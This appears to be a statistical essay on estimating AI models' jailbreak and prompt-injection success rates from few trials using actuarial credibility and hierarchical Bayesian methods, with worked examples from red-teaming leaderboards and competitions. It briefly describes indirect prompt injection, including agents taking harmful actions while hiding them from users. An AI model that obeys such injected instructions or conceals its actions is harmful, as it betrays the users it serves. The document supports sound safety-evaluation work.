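| 3 | 15% | 11.7% |
| 8 | 40% | 28.3% |

The weight is much larger than the one fifth in the invented pool because these models differ much more from each other.

With a full distribution, the tester can also see how far off the estimate might be. About 56% of the models in this pool would go 20 trials without a success. Their true rates average 1.7%, and half are below 0.8%, but one in twenty is above 6.4%. Safety testers worry about those high rates, which the average alone doesn't show.

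If the rates don't follow a Beta distribution, the formula still gives the straight line that comes closest to the Bayesian answer on average, but the fit can be poor. In a pool where 73% of models have a rate of 1% and 27% have a rate of 15.8%, the mean is again 5% and VHM is again 0.0043, so K, Z and all the estimates in the table are unchanged. A model that produces dangerous output in 3 of 20 trials almost certainly belongs to the worse group, and the Bayesian estimate for it is 15.6%. The formula gives only 11.7% because it pulls the estimate toward the 5% mean, a rate that no model in the pool has. For a model with no dangerous outputs in 20 trials, the Bayesian estimate is 1.2%, so the formula is slightly cautious in that case.

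This limitation comes from using only two variances instead of the full distribution of rates, which would be hard to learn from four models. But a tester who suspects that models come in two kinds, such as those with a working filter and those without, should model the two kinds directly.

### Accuracy on average and accuracy for one model

The derivation minimised an expected error, and the expectation ran over models drawn from the pool. It made no promise about any particular one. For a model whose true rate is p, the expected squared error of the mixed estimate is

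Z² × p(1 − p)/n + (1 − Z)² × (p − μ)²

The second term is the square of the bias, the amount by which pooling moves the estimate away from the truth on average. It grows with the model's distance from μ. This is how it works out for the Beta(0.5, 9.5) pool with 20 trials:

| True rate | Average mixed estimate | Typical error, own rate | Typical error, mixed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |
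| 1% | 2.3% | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 8.3% | 6.7 points | 4.8 points |
| 20% | 15.0% | 8.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 40% | 28.3% | 11.0 points | 13.8 points |

For a model with a true rate of 40%, pooling raises the expected squared error from 0.012 to 0.019, and the pooled estimate averages 28%. Pooling lowers the expected squared error for true rates between about 0.7% and 27% and raises it outside that range.

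Roughly three in ten models in this pool fall outside this range, which is more than one might expect from an optimal method. Nearly all of them are at the safe end, where pooling overstates their rates by less than two points, which is harmless. The 1.5% of models with rates above 27% are the problem. They are too rare to affect the average error much, so they have little influence on a weight chosen to minimise that average. A model with a rate of 40% or more would turn up only about once in 500 draws, but finding such models is a large part of the purpose of red teaming.

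Squared error also poorly reflects what a safety tester cares about, because it treats an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size as equally bad. Dean's objection is that an error of a given size counts the same whether the true rate is tiny or huge. He suggests taking logarithms first, which makes the errors relative. A tester can't do that directly with 0 out of 20, since zero has no logarithm.

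The worry about the 40% model has a good answer, because the tester never sees a true rate, only a record such as 8 out of 20. Among all models with a true rate of 40%, the own rate is right on average and the mixed estimate is much too low. But among all models in this pool with a record of 8 out of 20, the true rate averages 28.3%. The mixed estimate matches that average, and the own rate is much too high because most of those models had some bad luck. Similarly, the models with clean runs have an average true rate of 1.7%, so their own rate of 0% is too low.

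Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, explain shrinkage by noting that predicting true values from observed ones is a different regression problem from predicting observed values from true ones, with a different best-fitting line. A tester who has only observations needs to solve the first problem. In a related point, Bühlmann thought in 1967 that a small squared error was not enough to justify an estimate, and preferred to require that every class of customers with the same record "pay its own way". The mean of the Bayesian distribution meets that requirement, and so does the credibility estimate when credibility is exact.

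So if the new model is an ordinary draw from the pool, the average is a good guide to that model. Morris (2012) evaluates shrinkage this way, averaging over the distribution of true values as well as over the data. In an example with hospital data, the shrinkage estimates met this averaged standard for each hospital, not only for the group as a whole.

However, the reply depends entirely on the pool. The 28.3% estimate is right for a record of 8 out of 20 only if rates of 40% are as rare among models like this one as they are in Beta(0.5, 9.5). Fewer than one in 100 models from that pool would have 8 or more successes in 20 trials. A tester who gets such a result has some reason to think that the model does not belong to that pool, in which case 28.3% is an average over the wrong models.

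Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, calls this the question of relevance. His example has 1,500 unknown quantities in two clusters, each measured once with some noise. Adjusting each measurement using an overall distribution estimated from the data cuts the average squared error by more than 40%. Efron points out that one cluster could be traffic accidents and the other flood damage. An actuary planning next year's rates might still welcome the 40% reduction, but for a conclusion about a single case, "we wouldn't want to mix traffic accidents with flood claims". A tester with one model to sign off needs a conclusion about a single case, and the formula for Z includes no test of whether the pool mixes unlike cases.

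### Shrinkage without a shared distribution

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed that shrinkage lowers the total error over three or more estimates, whatever the true values are. Their theorem appears to let a tester avoid this difficulty by shrinking the estimates without assuming a shared distribution.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give the rule in its simplest form. There are k independent measurements, each normally distributed around its own true value with a variance of 1. Someone makes an initial guess at each true value. The rule multiplies each measurement's distance from its guess by

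1 − (k − 2)/S

where S is the sum of the squared distances. This factor does the job of Z, but the measurements themselves determine it. If they lie far from the guesses, S is large and the rule hardly shrinks anything. Left alone, the k measurements have a total expected squared error of k. The rule's total is always below k, and it drops to 2 if all the guesses are exactly right. If the target is the average of the measurements instead of an outside guess, k − 3 replaces k − 2, and the rule needs at least four of them.

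Efron and Morris applied the rule to baseball, using the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The rule gave each player's own record a weight of 0.209, about the same as the tester's 20 trials get in the invented pool. Total squared error, on a transformed scale, fell from 17.56 to 5.01.

Shrinkage made the predictions worse for three of the 18 players. One was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was unusually good. He had hit .400 so far, the rule predicted .290, and he finished the season at .346. The rule's error of .056 was only slightly larger than the .054 error from using his early average. Efron and Morris show that shrinkage can raise the expected squared error for one member of a group of k to about k/4 times what it would otherwise have been. For 18 players that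 factor is about 4.6. It increases with the size of the group because one outlier among many ordinary members does little to increase S.

An earlier article by Efron and Morris had found the same weakness in the ordinary Bayesian estimate, which has a high expected error when the true value is far from the prior mean. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a guide for economists, says that when estimating school quality, it may be worth tolerating a large bias for a handful of schools if the goal is good average performance across all of them. That is reasonable for someone studying a whole school system, but much less so when the large bias is in the estimate for a model that a developer is about to release.

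The theorem also doesn't apply directly to small counts of rare events. Efron and Morris chose 45 attempts so that the normal distribution would be a satisfactory approximation, and their transformation keeps the variance close to 1 for success rates between 15% and 85%. Twenty trials at a rate of 5% fall well short of both conditions. With raw counts, no fixed weight below 1 can reduce the total error for every set of true rates. For example, if some models never produce dangerous outputs and others always do, their observed rates are exactly right, and any shrinkage makes them wrong.

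Surprisingly, the James–Stein result holds even when the quantities are unrelated. Vassend and colleagues discuss an example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Shrinking all 19 numbers toward their common average still lowers the expected total error. If 40% of a sample of Chicago's cars are foreign, the common average is about 27%, so the estimate for foreign cars falls below 40%. But if someone had recorded the 60% of domestic cars instead, that estimate would fall below 60%, and the two estimates would no longer add up to 100%. Both versions lower the expected total error, but only one can have moved the car estimate closer to the truth.

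A tester could therefore add data on Chicago's cars to a pool of AI models and, under the theorem's conditions, still expect a lower total error. That improvement would not be evidence that the cars are relevant to the new model's dangerous-output rate. Similarly, a lower total error after adding another developer's models would not be evidence that those models are relevant to it.

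## Estimating the two variances from a handful of models

To use the weight n/(n + K), a tester needs a value for K. Dean describes two shortcuts: an actuary can pick K by judgment, as Whitney did, or use the K that would have given the best forecasts in earlier uses of the formula. Red-team testers have no earlier uses to look back on, and a K picked by judgment is hard to defend to a developer who dislikes the result. The remaining option is to estimate EVPV and VHM from the older models' results and divide EVPV by VHM.

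### Equal numbers of trials

Suppose the tester has R older models with n trials each, and x_i is the observed rate for model i. The estimate of EVPV is the average over the models of

n/(n − 1) × x_i(1 − x_i)

The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for using the observed rate in place of the true one, because outcomes always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true rate. At 200 trials, it adds half a percent to the variance estimate.

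VHM takes two steps. The tester first computes the sample variance of the observed rates around their average x̄,

S² = Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (R − 1)

and then subtracts the part of it that luck would produce:

VHM = S² − EVPV/n

S² overestimates VHM on average, because both luck and real differences between the models add to it. Its expected value is VHM + EVPV/n, and Dean warns in capitals that it is "NOT" the estimate of VHM. If four models all had a true rate of 6% and got 20 trials each, their observed rates would still have a standard deviation of about 5.3 percentage points.

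The four older models in the invented example have rates of 2%, 5%, 8% and 9% from 200 trials each, which give an EVPV of 0.0559 and an S² of 0.0010. Luck accounts for 0.0559/200 = 0.00028 of S², leaving a VHM of 0.00072. K is then 78, and 20 trials on a new model get a weight of 0.20. Without subtracting the part due to luck, K would be 56 and the weight would be 0.26.

Skipping the subtraction is a small mistake here because the older models have many trials each. If they had the same true differences but only 20 trials each, S² would average about 0.0035, mostly from chance. Without the subtraction, K would then come out near 16, and the new model's 20 trials would get a weight of 0.56, almost three times what it should be.

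### Unequal numbers of trials

Older models rarely have equal numbers of trials. Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the method to cover this, on the assumption that the random variance of a customer's average falls in proportion to the size of the record. Dean gives their formulas for any measure of size, such as payroll or insured vehicles. They become simpler for yes/no trials. Let n_i be the number of trials on model i, N the total number of trials, and x̄ the total number of successes divided by N. Then

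EVPV = Σ n_i x_i(1 − x_i) / (N − R)

VHM = [Σ n_i(x_i − x̄)² − (R − 1) × EVPV] / (N − Σ n_i²/N)

The term (R − 1) × EVPV is the average value the preceding sum would have if all the models had the same true rate, so subtracting it still removes the effect of luck. When every model has the same number of trials, both formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

Suppose the four older models have the same observed rates as before, but the tester ran 400 trials on the 2% model, 200 on the 5% model and 100 on each of the others. EVPV is then 0.0413, VHM is 0.00087 and K is 48. The weight for 20 trials rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Most of the change comes from EVPV, which falls because it now depends heavily on the 2% model, whose low rate gives it a low variance.

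Dividing all successes by all trials gives a pooled rate of 4.4%, because half the trials were on the safest model. But when one model has 400 trials, the later ones add almost no information about how other models behave. Dean instead weights each model's rate by its credibility weight. Here those weights are 0.89, 0.81, 0.68 and 0.68, and the pooled rate becomes 5.7%. Dean does this because an insurer wants its premiums to add up to the total losses, but the adjustment matters to a tester too. For a new model with no successes in 20 trials, it raises the estimate from 3.1% to 4.0%.

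Dean also cautions that a large customer often varies more than the same volume of small, independent customers would, so it should get less weight than the formula gives it. Trials that share a few prompts have the same problem, so each n_i should be the effective number of trials, adjusted for clustering.

### A worked case from FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published counts that suit these formulas unusually well. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four leading models and counted how many worked broadly. An attack counted only if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains, after two rounds of screening on smaller sets. Each trial is therefore one attack, and the rate is the share of random attacks that work broadly, not the chance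 that a single request gets a dangerous answer.

| Model | Attacks that worked broadly, of 1,000 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% |

According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), all four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, though there were small differences. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the others and with a lower output length limit, and it screened Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning level and the other two at high. Timm and colleagues expect more reasoning to make a model harder to break, so the difference in reasoning level shouldn't have made the two models with no failures look safer. The counts measure safeguards, not how capable each model is or whether its dangerous answers were accurate.

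The average of x(1 − x), with its small correction, gives an EVPV of 0.0192. The sample variance of the four rates is 0.000884. Luck accounts for only 0.0192/1,000 = 0.000019 of that, so VHM is 0.000865 and

K = 0.0192 / 0.000865 ≈ 22

A model with 1,000 trials gets a weight of 0.98, so pooling hardly changes any of the four estimates. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 rises from 0% to 0.04%. A new model with 20 trials gets a weight of 0.47, more than twice what it would get in the invented pool.

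That weight depends a great deal on which models FAR.AI happened to test:

| Model left out | Pooled rate | K | Z at 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 22 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.6% | 58 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.7% | 25 | 0.45 |

If one of 20 attacks worked on a new model, the estimate would be 3.4% with all four models in the pool and 1.7% without Grok. Grok affects the estimate both by raising the pooled rate and by supplying most of the evidence that models differ.

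Errors in the individual counts matter much less. The 1,000 attacks recombine 67 building blocks, so their results are surely correlated, but even a design effect of 10 would raise K only from 22 to 28. The automated judge is a larger concern. In a sample of 600 outputs, it missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, which is plausible for a gap as large as 63 to zero.

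K also depends on the attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 for the same study, of which 385 worked broadly on Grok, 231 on Gemini and again none on the other two. EVPV is then 0.107, VHM is 0.142, and K is only 0.75. A single trial would get a weight of 0.57, and 20 trials would get 0.96. The expert's attacks separated the same four models so sharply that the pooled mean gets less weight than one trial. A tester who can run only 20 trials may gain more by choosing attacks that separate models well than by refining the statistics. A K estimated from one set of attacks also can't be used with another.

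### What four models can reveal about the spread

FAR.AI's 4,000 trials make it easy to forget that VHM is a variance estimated from four numbers. A standard interval for a variance shows how little that is. Take the invented pool again, with the same observed variance and the same 200 trials per model, and suppose that the rates came from four, eight or thirty models:

| Models in the pool | 95% interval for K | Z at 20 trials |
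|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to about 1,400 | 0.01 to 0.83 |
| 8 | 14 to 355 | 0.05 to 0.58 |
| 30 | 37 to 158 | 0.11 to 0.35 |

These intervals are rough because they treat the observed rates as normally distributed. But with only four models, the results are compatible with giving the new model's trials almost no weight or almost all the weight. More trials on the same four models would reduce the random error in each rate, but the tester would still have only four rates from which to estimate the variance between models.

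Insurers usually have the opposite problem, with many policies but little data on each. One of Dean's examples has 1,000 car policies, which is plenty for estimating how much drivers differ. But the actuary has only three years of records per policy, and 533 of the policies had no claims.

Dean is not very concerned about errors in K, and cites Mahler for the view that a reasonable value does nearly as well as the most precise one. This holds for average error. In the invented pool, the typical error of the mixed estimate is 2.4 percentage points with the right K and 2.5 with half or double that value. K has a larger effect on the estimate for a single model. With 3 successes in 20 trials, the estimate is 9.1% with half the right K and 7.0% with double. If a developer had promised to stay under 8%, whether the model passed would depend on the choice of K.

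### When the estimate of VHM is negative

Subtracting the variance expected from chance can make the estimated variance between models negative. Suppose four models have 1, 1, 0 and 2 successes in 20 trials each. Their rates are 5%, 5%, 0% and 10%, with an average of 5%.

S² = (0 + 0 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) / 3 = 0.00167

EVPV = 20/19 × (0.0475 + 0.0475 + 0 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.0487

VHM = 0.00167 − 0.0487/20 = −0.00077

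A variance can't be negative, so analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. K is then infinite, Z is zero, and every model gets an estimate of 5%, including the one with no successes and the one with two.

The counts show less spread than luck alone would typically produce, so they give no evidence that the models' true averages differ. They also don't establish that the averages are all the same, which Dean writes is what one usually concludes from a negative estimate. With 20 trials per model, a large difference could easily be missed. The exact 95% interval for 2 successes in 20 trials is 1.2% to 32%, and a model with no successes could have a rate of 10% or of nearly zero.

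Suppose the observed rates of the four older models in the invented example are their true rates. If the tester had run 20 trials on each model instead of 200, the estimate of VHM would be zero or negative more than 40% of the time.

Rare events make this worse. When all models have the same number of trials, the VHM estimate can be positive only if at least one model has two or more successes. If there is only one success across all models, the estimate is exactly zero, whether each model had 20 trials or 20,000. A tester looking for very rare outputs could run a large study and still get an estimate of no difference between models every time.

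A weight of zero can produce absurd estimates. If a fifth model produced dangerous output in 10 of its 20 trials, a tester who kept the K from the first four would still estimate its rate at 5%. In practice the tester would add the fifth model to the pool and recompute, and VHM would become positive. But a model's own results should affect its estimate without the weight first having to jump from one extreme to the other.

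Replacing negative values with zero also makes the estimator biased. Without the replacement, it is right on average because estimates that are too low balance those that are too high. With the replacement, it is too high on average over many pools, even though an estimate of zero is too low for any pool whose models differ. Dean adds that Z is biased even when the estimates of both variances are unbiased.

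If every count is zero, both variance estimates are zero and K is 0/0, which is undefined. This can happen with real data. Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and no attack worked broadly on either. A tester who pooled those two with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have 4,000 trials without a success. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on a shared rate would be below 0.08%. But the formula would not produce a weight for a new model, so the tester would have no way to decide how seriously to take one success in its first 20 trials.

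### Putting a prior on the spread

A hierarchical model avoids these failures by using a range of possible spreads instead of picking one. It usually works on the log-odds scale, where a rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), so 5% becomes −2.94. Log-odds can take any value, so the model never predicts a negative rate. At low rates, equal steps on this scale correspond to roughly equal ratios, so 1% and 2% are about as far apart as 5% and 10%.

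In the simplest version, the models' log-odds follow a normal distribution with centre m and standard deviation τ (tau), which measures how much models differ. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible different values of m and τ are before any trials, and updates it with the counts. Each model's estimate is an average over the possible values of m and τ, weighted by their updated plausibility. If τ is near zero, the estimates are nearly identical, and if τ is large, each stays close to that model's observed rate.

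AISI has built software for such models, called *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). They designed it for evaluations where each attempt is expensive, including those with fewer than 20 data points. The usual rule of thumb for t-tests, they note, is at least 20 to 30 data points per group. HiBayES treats each pass or fail as a yes/no trial and fits the log-odds of success. It can nest repeated attempts within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains, for several AI models at once. Groups at each level inform one another's estimates, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another.

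*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up, compared four ways to estimate the uncertainty of a score: simple confidence intervals, resampling individual questions, resampling whole clusters of questions, and HiBayES's hierarchical models. It used question-and-answer benchmarks for two comparisons and an agentic benchmark for a third, in which it also varied the amount of data. Methods that ignored the hierarchical structure gave biased estimates that could make AI models appear to differ when they did not. Resampling clusters accounted for the structure, but its estimates changed a lot when there was less data. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

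That stability is useful, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate. A strong prior also makes estimates stable, because it keeps them from following the data. "Fewer than 20 data points" refers to the data in each group, and a tester with four models has only four groups from which to learn τ, whatever software they use. Luettgau and colleagues list the choice of prior among the analyst's decisions, and that choice is important with so few groups.

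The counts 1, 1, 0 and 2 illustrate how much the result depends on the prior. To keep the arithmetic short, the table holds the centre at 5% and varies only τ. The fourth column shows the probability of these counts relative to their probability if all models were identical. The fifth shows the same comparison for eight models, with the four counts repeated.

| τ | Range of true rates for 95% of models | Estimate after 0 of 20 / 2 of 20 | Relative probability, 4 models | Relative probability, 8 models |
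|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% only | 5.0% / 5.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.9% to 12% | 4.4% / 6.4% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.7% to 27% | 3.4% / 8.2% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 73% | 2.0% / 9.4% | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The formula gives the top row as its estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty. But the counts are still nearly half as probable as in the top row when τ is 1, which would make some models more than thirty times as dangerous as others. With four models, only the last row looks doubtful, and it takes eight models to make that row very implausible.

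Now compare two priors for τ, both shaped like the right half of a bell curve. The narrow one has a scale of 0.5 and gives about a 5% chance that τ exceeds 1. The wide one has a scale of 2 and puts that chance at 62%. The table shows the resulting estimates for the model with 2 successes, and for a newly tested model with 5 successes in 20 trials:

| Record | Older models | Narrow prior | Wide prior |
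|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 4 | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| 2 of 20 | 8 | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| 5 of 20 | 4 | 11.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 of 20 | 8 | 10.4% | 14.5% |

The choice of prior makes little difference to the estimate for an unremarkable model, and doubling the number of older models halves that difference. For the model with 5 successes, the two priors give estimates six percentage points apart with four older models and four points apart with eight. The gap is largest for a model that looks much worse than the others, which is the one a tester most needs to get right. Either estimate is still better than the 5% that a VHM of zero would give the new model.

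When every count is zero, a hierarchical model still produces an estimate where the formula can't, but the prior almost entirely determines it. FAR.AI's results have a milder form of this problem. Grok's observed rate is more than 20 times the upper bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the counts don't limit how far below that bound their true rates might be. Rates of 0.01% and 0.0001% are far apart in log-odds, yet both would probably give zero successes in 1,000 trials.

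A tester should therefore fix the prior before looking at the new model's results, show the estimate under at least one alternative, and base the prior on a larger set of models where one exists. One candidate is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models than FAR.AI's July test. In a public red-teaming contest in November 2026, the rate of successful attempts on 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. These are rates per attempt by human attackers, so a tester can't pool them with FAR.AI's counts, but they give a rough idea of τ. The two extremes are 3.8 apart in log-odds, and the range of 24 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.9 standard deviations, so τ is around 1. Under the narrow prior, a spread that large would have been barely plausible. With a scale of 1 instead, the estimate for the model with 5 successes, tested alongside four older ones, is about 15%.

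## Choosing which models to pool

Leaving Grok 4.5 out of FAR.AI's results nearly halved the weight given to a new model's 20 trials, so a tester has to choose the pool carefully. The four usual candidates are earlier versions from the same developer, current models of similar capability, models with similar safeguards, and every model tested under the same protocol.

### What actuaries look for in a pool

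Actuaries call the figure that receives the remaining weight, 1 − Z, the complement of credibility. Boor observes in *The Complement of Credibility* that when data are sparse, this figure can matter more than the weight given to the data. In the invented example, it supplies four fifths of the estimate.

Boor wants the complement to be an accurate and unbiased predictor, with errors independent of those in the customer's own record. It should also be available, easy to compute, and related to the customer in a way the insurer can explain. Accuracy and independence come from a formula for the error of a weighted estimate. If a is the typical error of the model's own rate, b is the typical error of the complement, and r is the correlation between the two errors, the best possible weight gives

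expected squared error = a²b²(1 − r²) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

Swapping a and b leaves the mixed estimate's error unchanged, so the complement's accuracy matters as much as the record's. In the invented example, the record's typical error (a) is 5.3 percentage points and the complement's (b) is 2.7. If the two errors are independent, the mixed estimate has a typical error of 2.4 points. Doubling the complement's error would raise this to 3.8. With the original errors but a correlation (r) of 0.5 between them, it would be 2.7, no better than using the pooled rate alone.

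Correlated errors are a risk in red teaming. A judge that misses the same kind of successful attack on every model, or an unusually easy set of prompts, shifts the new model's rate and the pooled rate in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't remove the error.

American actuaries also have a professional standard to follow, the Actuarial Standards Board's ASOP No. 25, *Credibility Procedures* (2013). It defines "relevant experience" as data that the actuary judges to be predictive of the quantity under study. These data should have characteristics similar to those of the customer's own data, and data that can't meet this test even after adjustment "should not be used". The actuary should also consider whether recent data predict better than old data, whether the customer's own record makes up much of the pool, and whether parts of the pool are unrepresentative. Because more homogeneous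 pools are usually smaller, the actuary should balance homogeneity against size.

Most of this applies directly to AI models. Besides the harm domain and the protocol, pooled models should match the new one in their safeguards and the tools they can use. But the standard also lists frequency among the characteristics that the actuary might expect to be similar, and the new model's frequency is the unknown that the tester is trying to estimate. The tester has to judge relevance from other features, preferably before seeing the new model's results. Otherwise, a developer whose model failed 3 of 20 trials could choose the pool that gives the lowest estimated rate.

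### Two sets of results to try the pools on

Two 2026 datasets cover enough models to check some of these choices. Both concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw only random names for the models and could switch between them freely, so effort was uneven across models. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as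 failures.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead ran a fixed set of attacks on 19 models in *INFUSE*, a benchmark that combines 40 tasks for command-line agents with 56 attack scenarios wherever the two are compatible. Across 26,220 runs without added defences, the attack success rate averaged 19.6% per model. It was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano.

The two sets of rates don't belong in one pool, because the competition's attackers could adapt and retry, while INFUSE used prepared attacks.

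### The four candidates

The rate for an earlier version from the same developer corresponds to an insurer's present rate. When there is no larger group to use, Boor describes updating the present rate for inflation. If a larger group exists, it is better to apply the group's overall change to the customer's present rate. For example, if a developer's last model had a rate of 2%, and rates across the field have since fallen by a quarter, the complement would be 1.5% rather than the field average of 6%.

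Boor simulated a class of customers whose true losses were always half those of its group. The group average overstated the class's losses every year. The class's present rate, adjusted by the group's change, started too high but soon became unbiased. This adjustment works because the class keeps its position relative to the group, which a developer's models may not do if the developer changes its safety training.

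An earlier version's record can also fail to be independent of the new version's. In *Errata for "The Complement of Credibility"* (2004), Boor added the condition that the present rate must not already include the new data. A tester would violate this condition by counting trials on a preview checkpoint in both versions' records.

Models of similar capability are what Boor calls a related class. An insurer with very few picture-framing shops might start from its rate for art stores and raise it to account for the sawdust. Grouping models by capability is only useful if capability predicts how often attacks succeed, and in these data it barely does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but Dziemian and colleagues report attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the test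 score and the attack success rate was −0.31, with a 95% interval from about −0.74 to 0.29.

In an even clearer case from INFUSE, GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each completed 92.5% of the tasks without an attack, but their success rates under attack were 12.6%, 26.3% and 41.9%. Pooling by capability makes much more sense when the test itself measures capability, as AISI's network attacks do.

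Safeguards are a more promising basis for pooling. Nguyen and colleagues added several defences to five models and tested them on a subset of INFUSE chosen because attacks often worked there. Explicit instructions to ignore injected commands lowered the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, so a pool that mixed models with and without such instructions would combine very different rates. But a shared safeguard doesn't guarantee similar rates either. Rewording the incoming text lowered the average by 16.3 percentage points but raised the rate for two of the five models.

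Choosing which models to pool is hard in practice because outsiders often don't know what safeguards a competitor uses. The competition's organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters outside the model, so those rates describe the models, not the products people use.

The pool of all tested models has the most data and usually the most bias. In one of Boor's insurance examples, a class of customers had losses of $50 per unit of exposure, while the group of similar classes averaged $55 and the whole business averaged $68. Boor preferred the $55 average because the $68 average, despite having less random error, seemed about $15 too high for this class.

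A tester short of data could also use rates that other developers publish, but these depend on each developer's prompts and judges. Boor treats competitors' insurance rates as a last resort for a similar reason, because they reflect marketing, judgment and different ways of handling claims. The tester could adjust the published rates with a method that Boor credits to Harwayne, which rescales data from other states to the local level of losses before using them. If several models had been tested under both the tester's protocol and another developer's, and their rates were twice as high under the developer's, the tester could halve that developer's rates for other models. This requires the ratio to be about the same for every model, and Gringras's results with scaffolds are a reason to doubt that it would be.

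### Pulling a version toward its family and the family toward the field

A tester can use both the developer's own models and the whole field through hierarchical credibility, William Jewell's 1970s extension of Bühlmann's method to several levels. The new version's estimate moves toward its family's, and the family's estimate moves toward the field's.

*Credibility estimators in multiplicative models* (Ohlsson, 2006) applies credibility weighting to Swedish car insurance pricing. There were about 2,500 car models from 96 brands, and most models had too few insured cars for a reliable rate. Knowing the brand helps most when a familiar manufacturer launches a new model, which has no claims record yet.

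The method splits VHM in two. Let W be the variance of true rates between models within a family, and B the variance of the average rates between families. A model with n trials and an observed rate x gets the weight

z = n / (n + EVPV/W)

The family's own average weights each model's rate by its z:

A = Σzx / Σz

The family estimate mixes this with the average for the field, μ:

F = q × A + (1 − q) × μ, where q = Σz / (Σz + W/B)

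The model's estimate is then

z × x + (1 − z) × F

If families don't differ, B and q are both zero, and every model's estimate moves toward the field average as in the ordinary formula. If models in a family barely differ, W is small, and the new model's own trials affect its estimate mainly by shifting the family average.

Suppose the older models with rates of 2% and 5%, each tested in 200 trials, come from the new model's developer. VHM for the invented pool was 0.00072. Four models are far too few to split it reliably, so assume that two thirds of it lies between families. The between-family variance B is then 0.00048, and the within-family variance W is 0.00024. With EVPV at 0.0559, EVPV/W is 233.

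The two older versions each get a z of 200/433 = 0.462, and the new model gets 20/253 = 0.079. With no successes in the 20 new trials, the family average is

A = (0.462 × 2% + 0.462 × 5% + 0.079 × 0%) / 1.003 = 3.2%

W/B is 0.5, so q is 1.003/1.503 = 0.67, and the family estimate is 0.67 × 3.2% + 0.33 × 6% = 4.1%. The new model's estimate is 0.079 × 0% + 0.921 × 4.1% = 3.8%, compared with 4.8% from the ordinary formula.

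| How VHM divides | Estimate after 0 of 20 | Estimate after 3 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No family level | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| 13% between families | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Two thirds between families | 3.8% | 5.7% |

The estimates in the last column may be unreliable. A model that produced dangerous output in 15% of its trials gets an estimate of 5.7%, lower than the field average, because its predecessors did well. That is right if model families are that consistent. If they aren't, the estimate is too low because it relies too heavily on models the developer no longer sells.

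### Whether family is a useful grouping

The competition seems to support grouping models by family. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%, compared with 3.2% across all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability, and cite an earlier competition that found the same.

Only three families in the competition had more than one model. Claude had three, and GPT and Amazon's Nova had two each. The other six models were the only ones from their families, so a gap between Gemini and Grok could be a difference between families or just between two models, and no analysis of these results can distinguish the two.

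INFUSE has at least two models in each of six families:

| Family | Attack success rates | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22.0%, 29.9% | 3,812 |
| Gemma | 13.8%, 18.7% | 3,599 |
| Qwen | 10.4%, 20.9%, 25.7% | 4,465 |
| GPT | 8.4%, 12.6%, 16.8%, 26.3%, 33.8% | 8,228 |
| Claude | 3.2%, 8.4%, 18.5% | 3,918 |
| Gemini | 17.6%, 20.2%, 23.2%, 41.9% | 2,198 |

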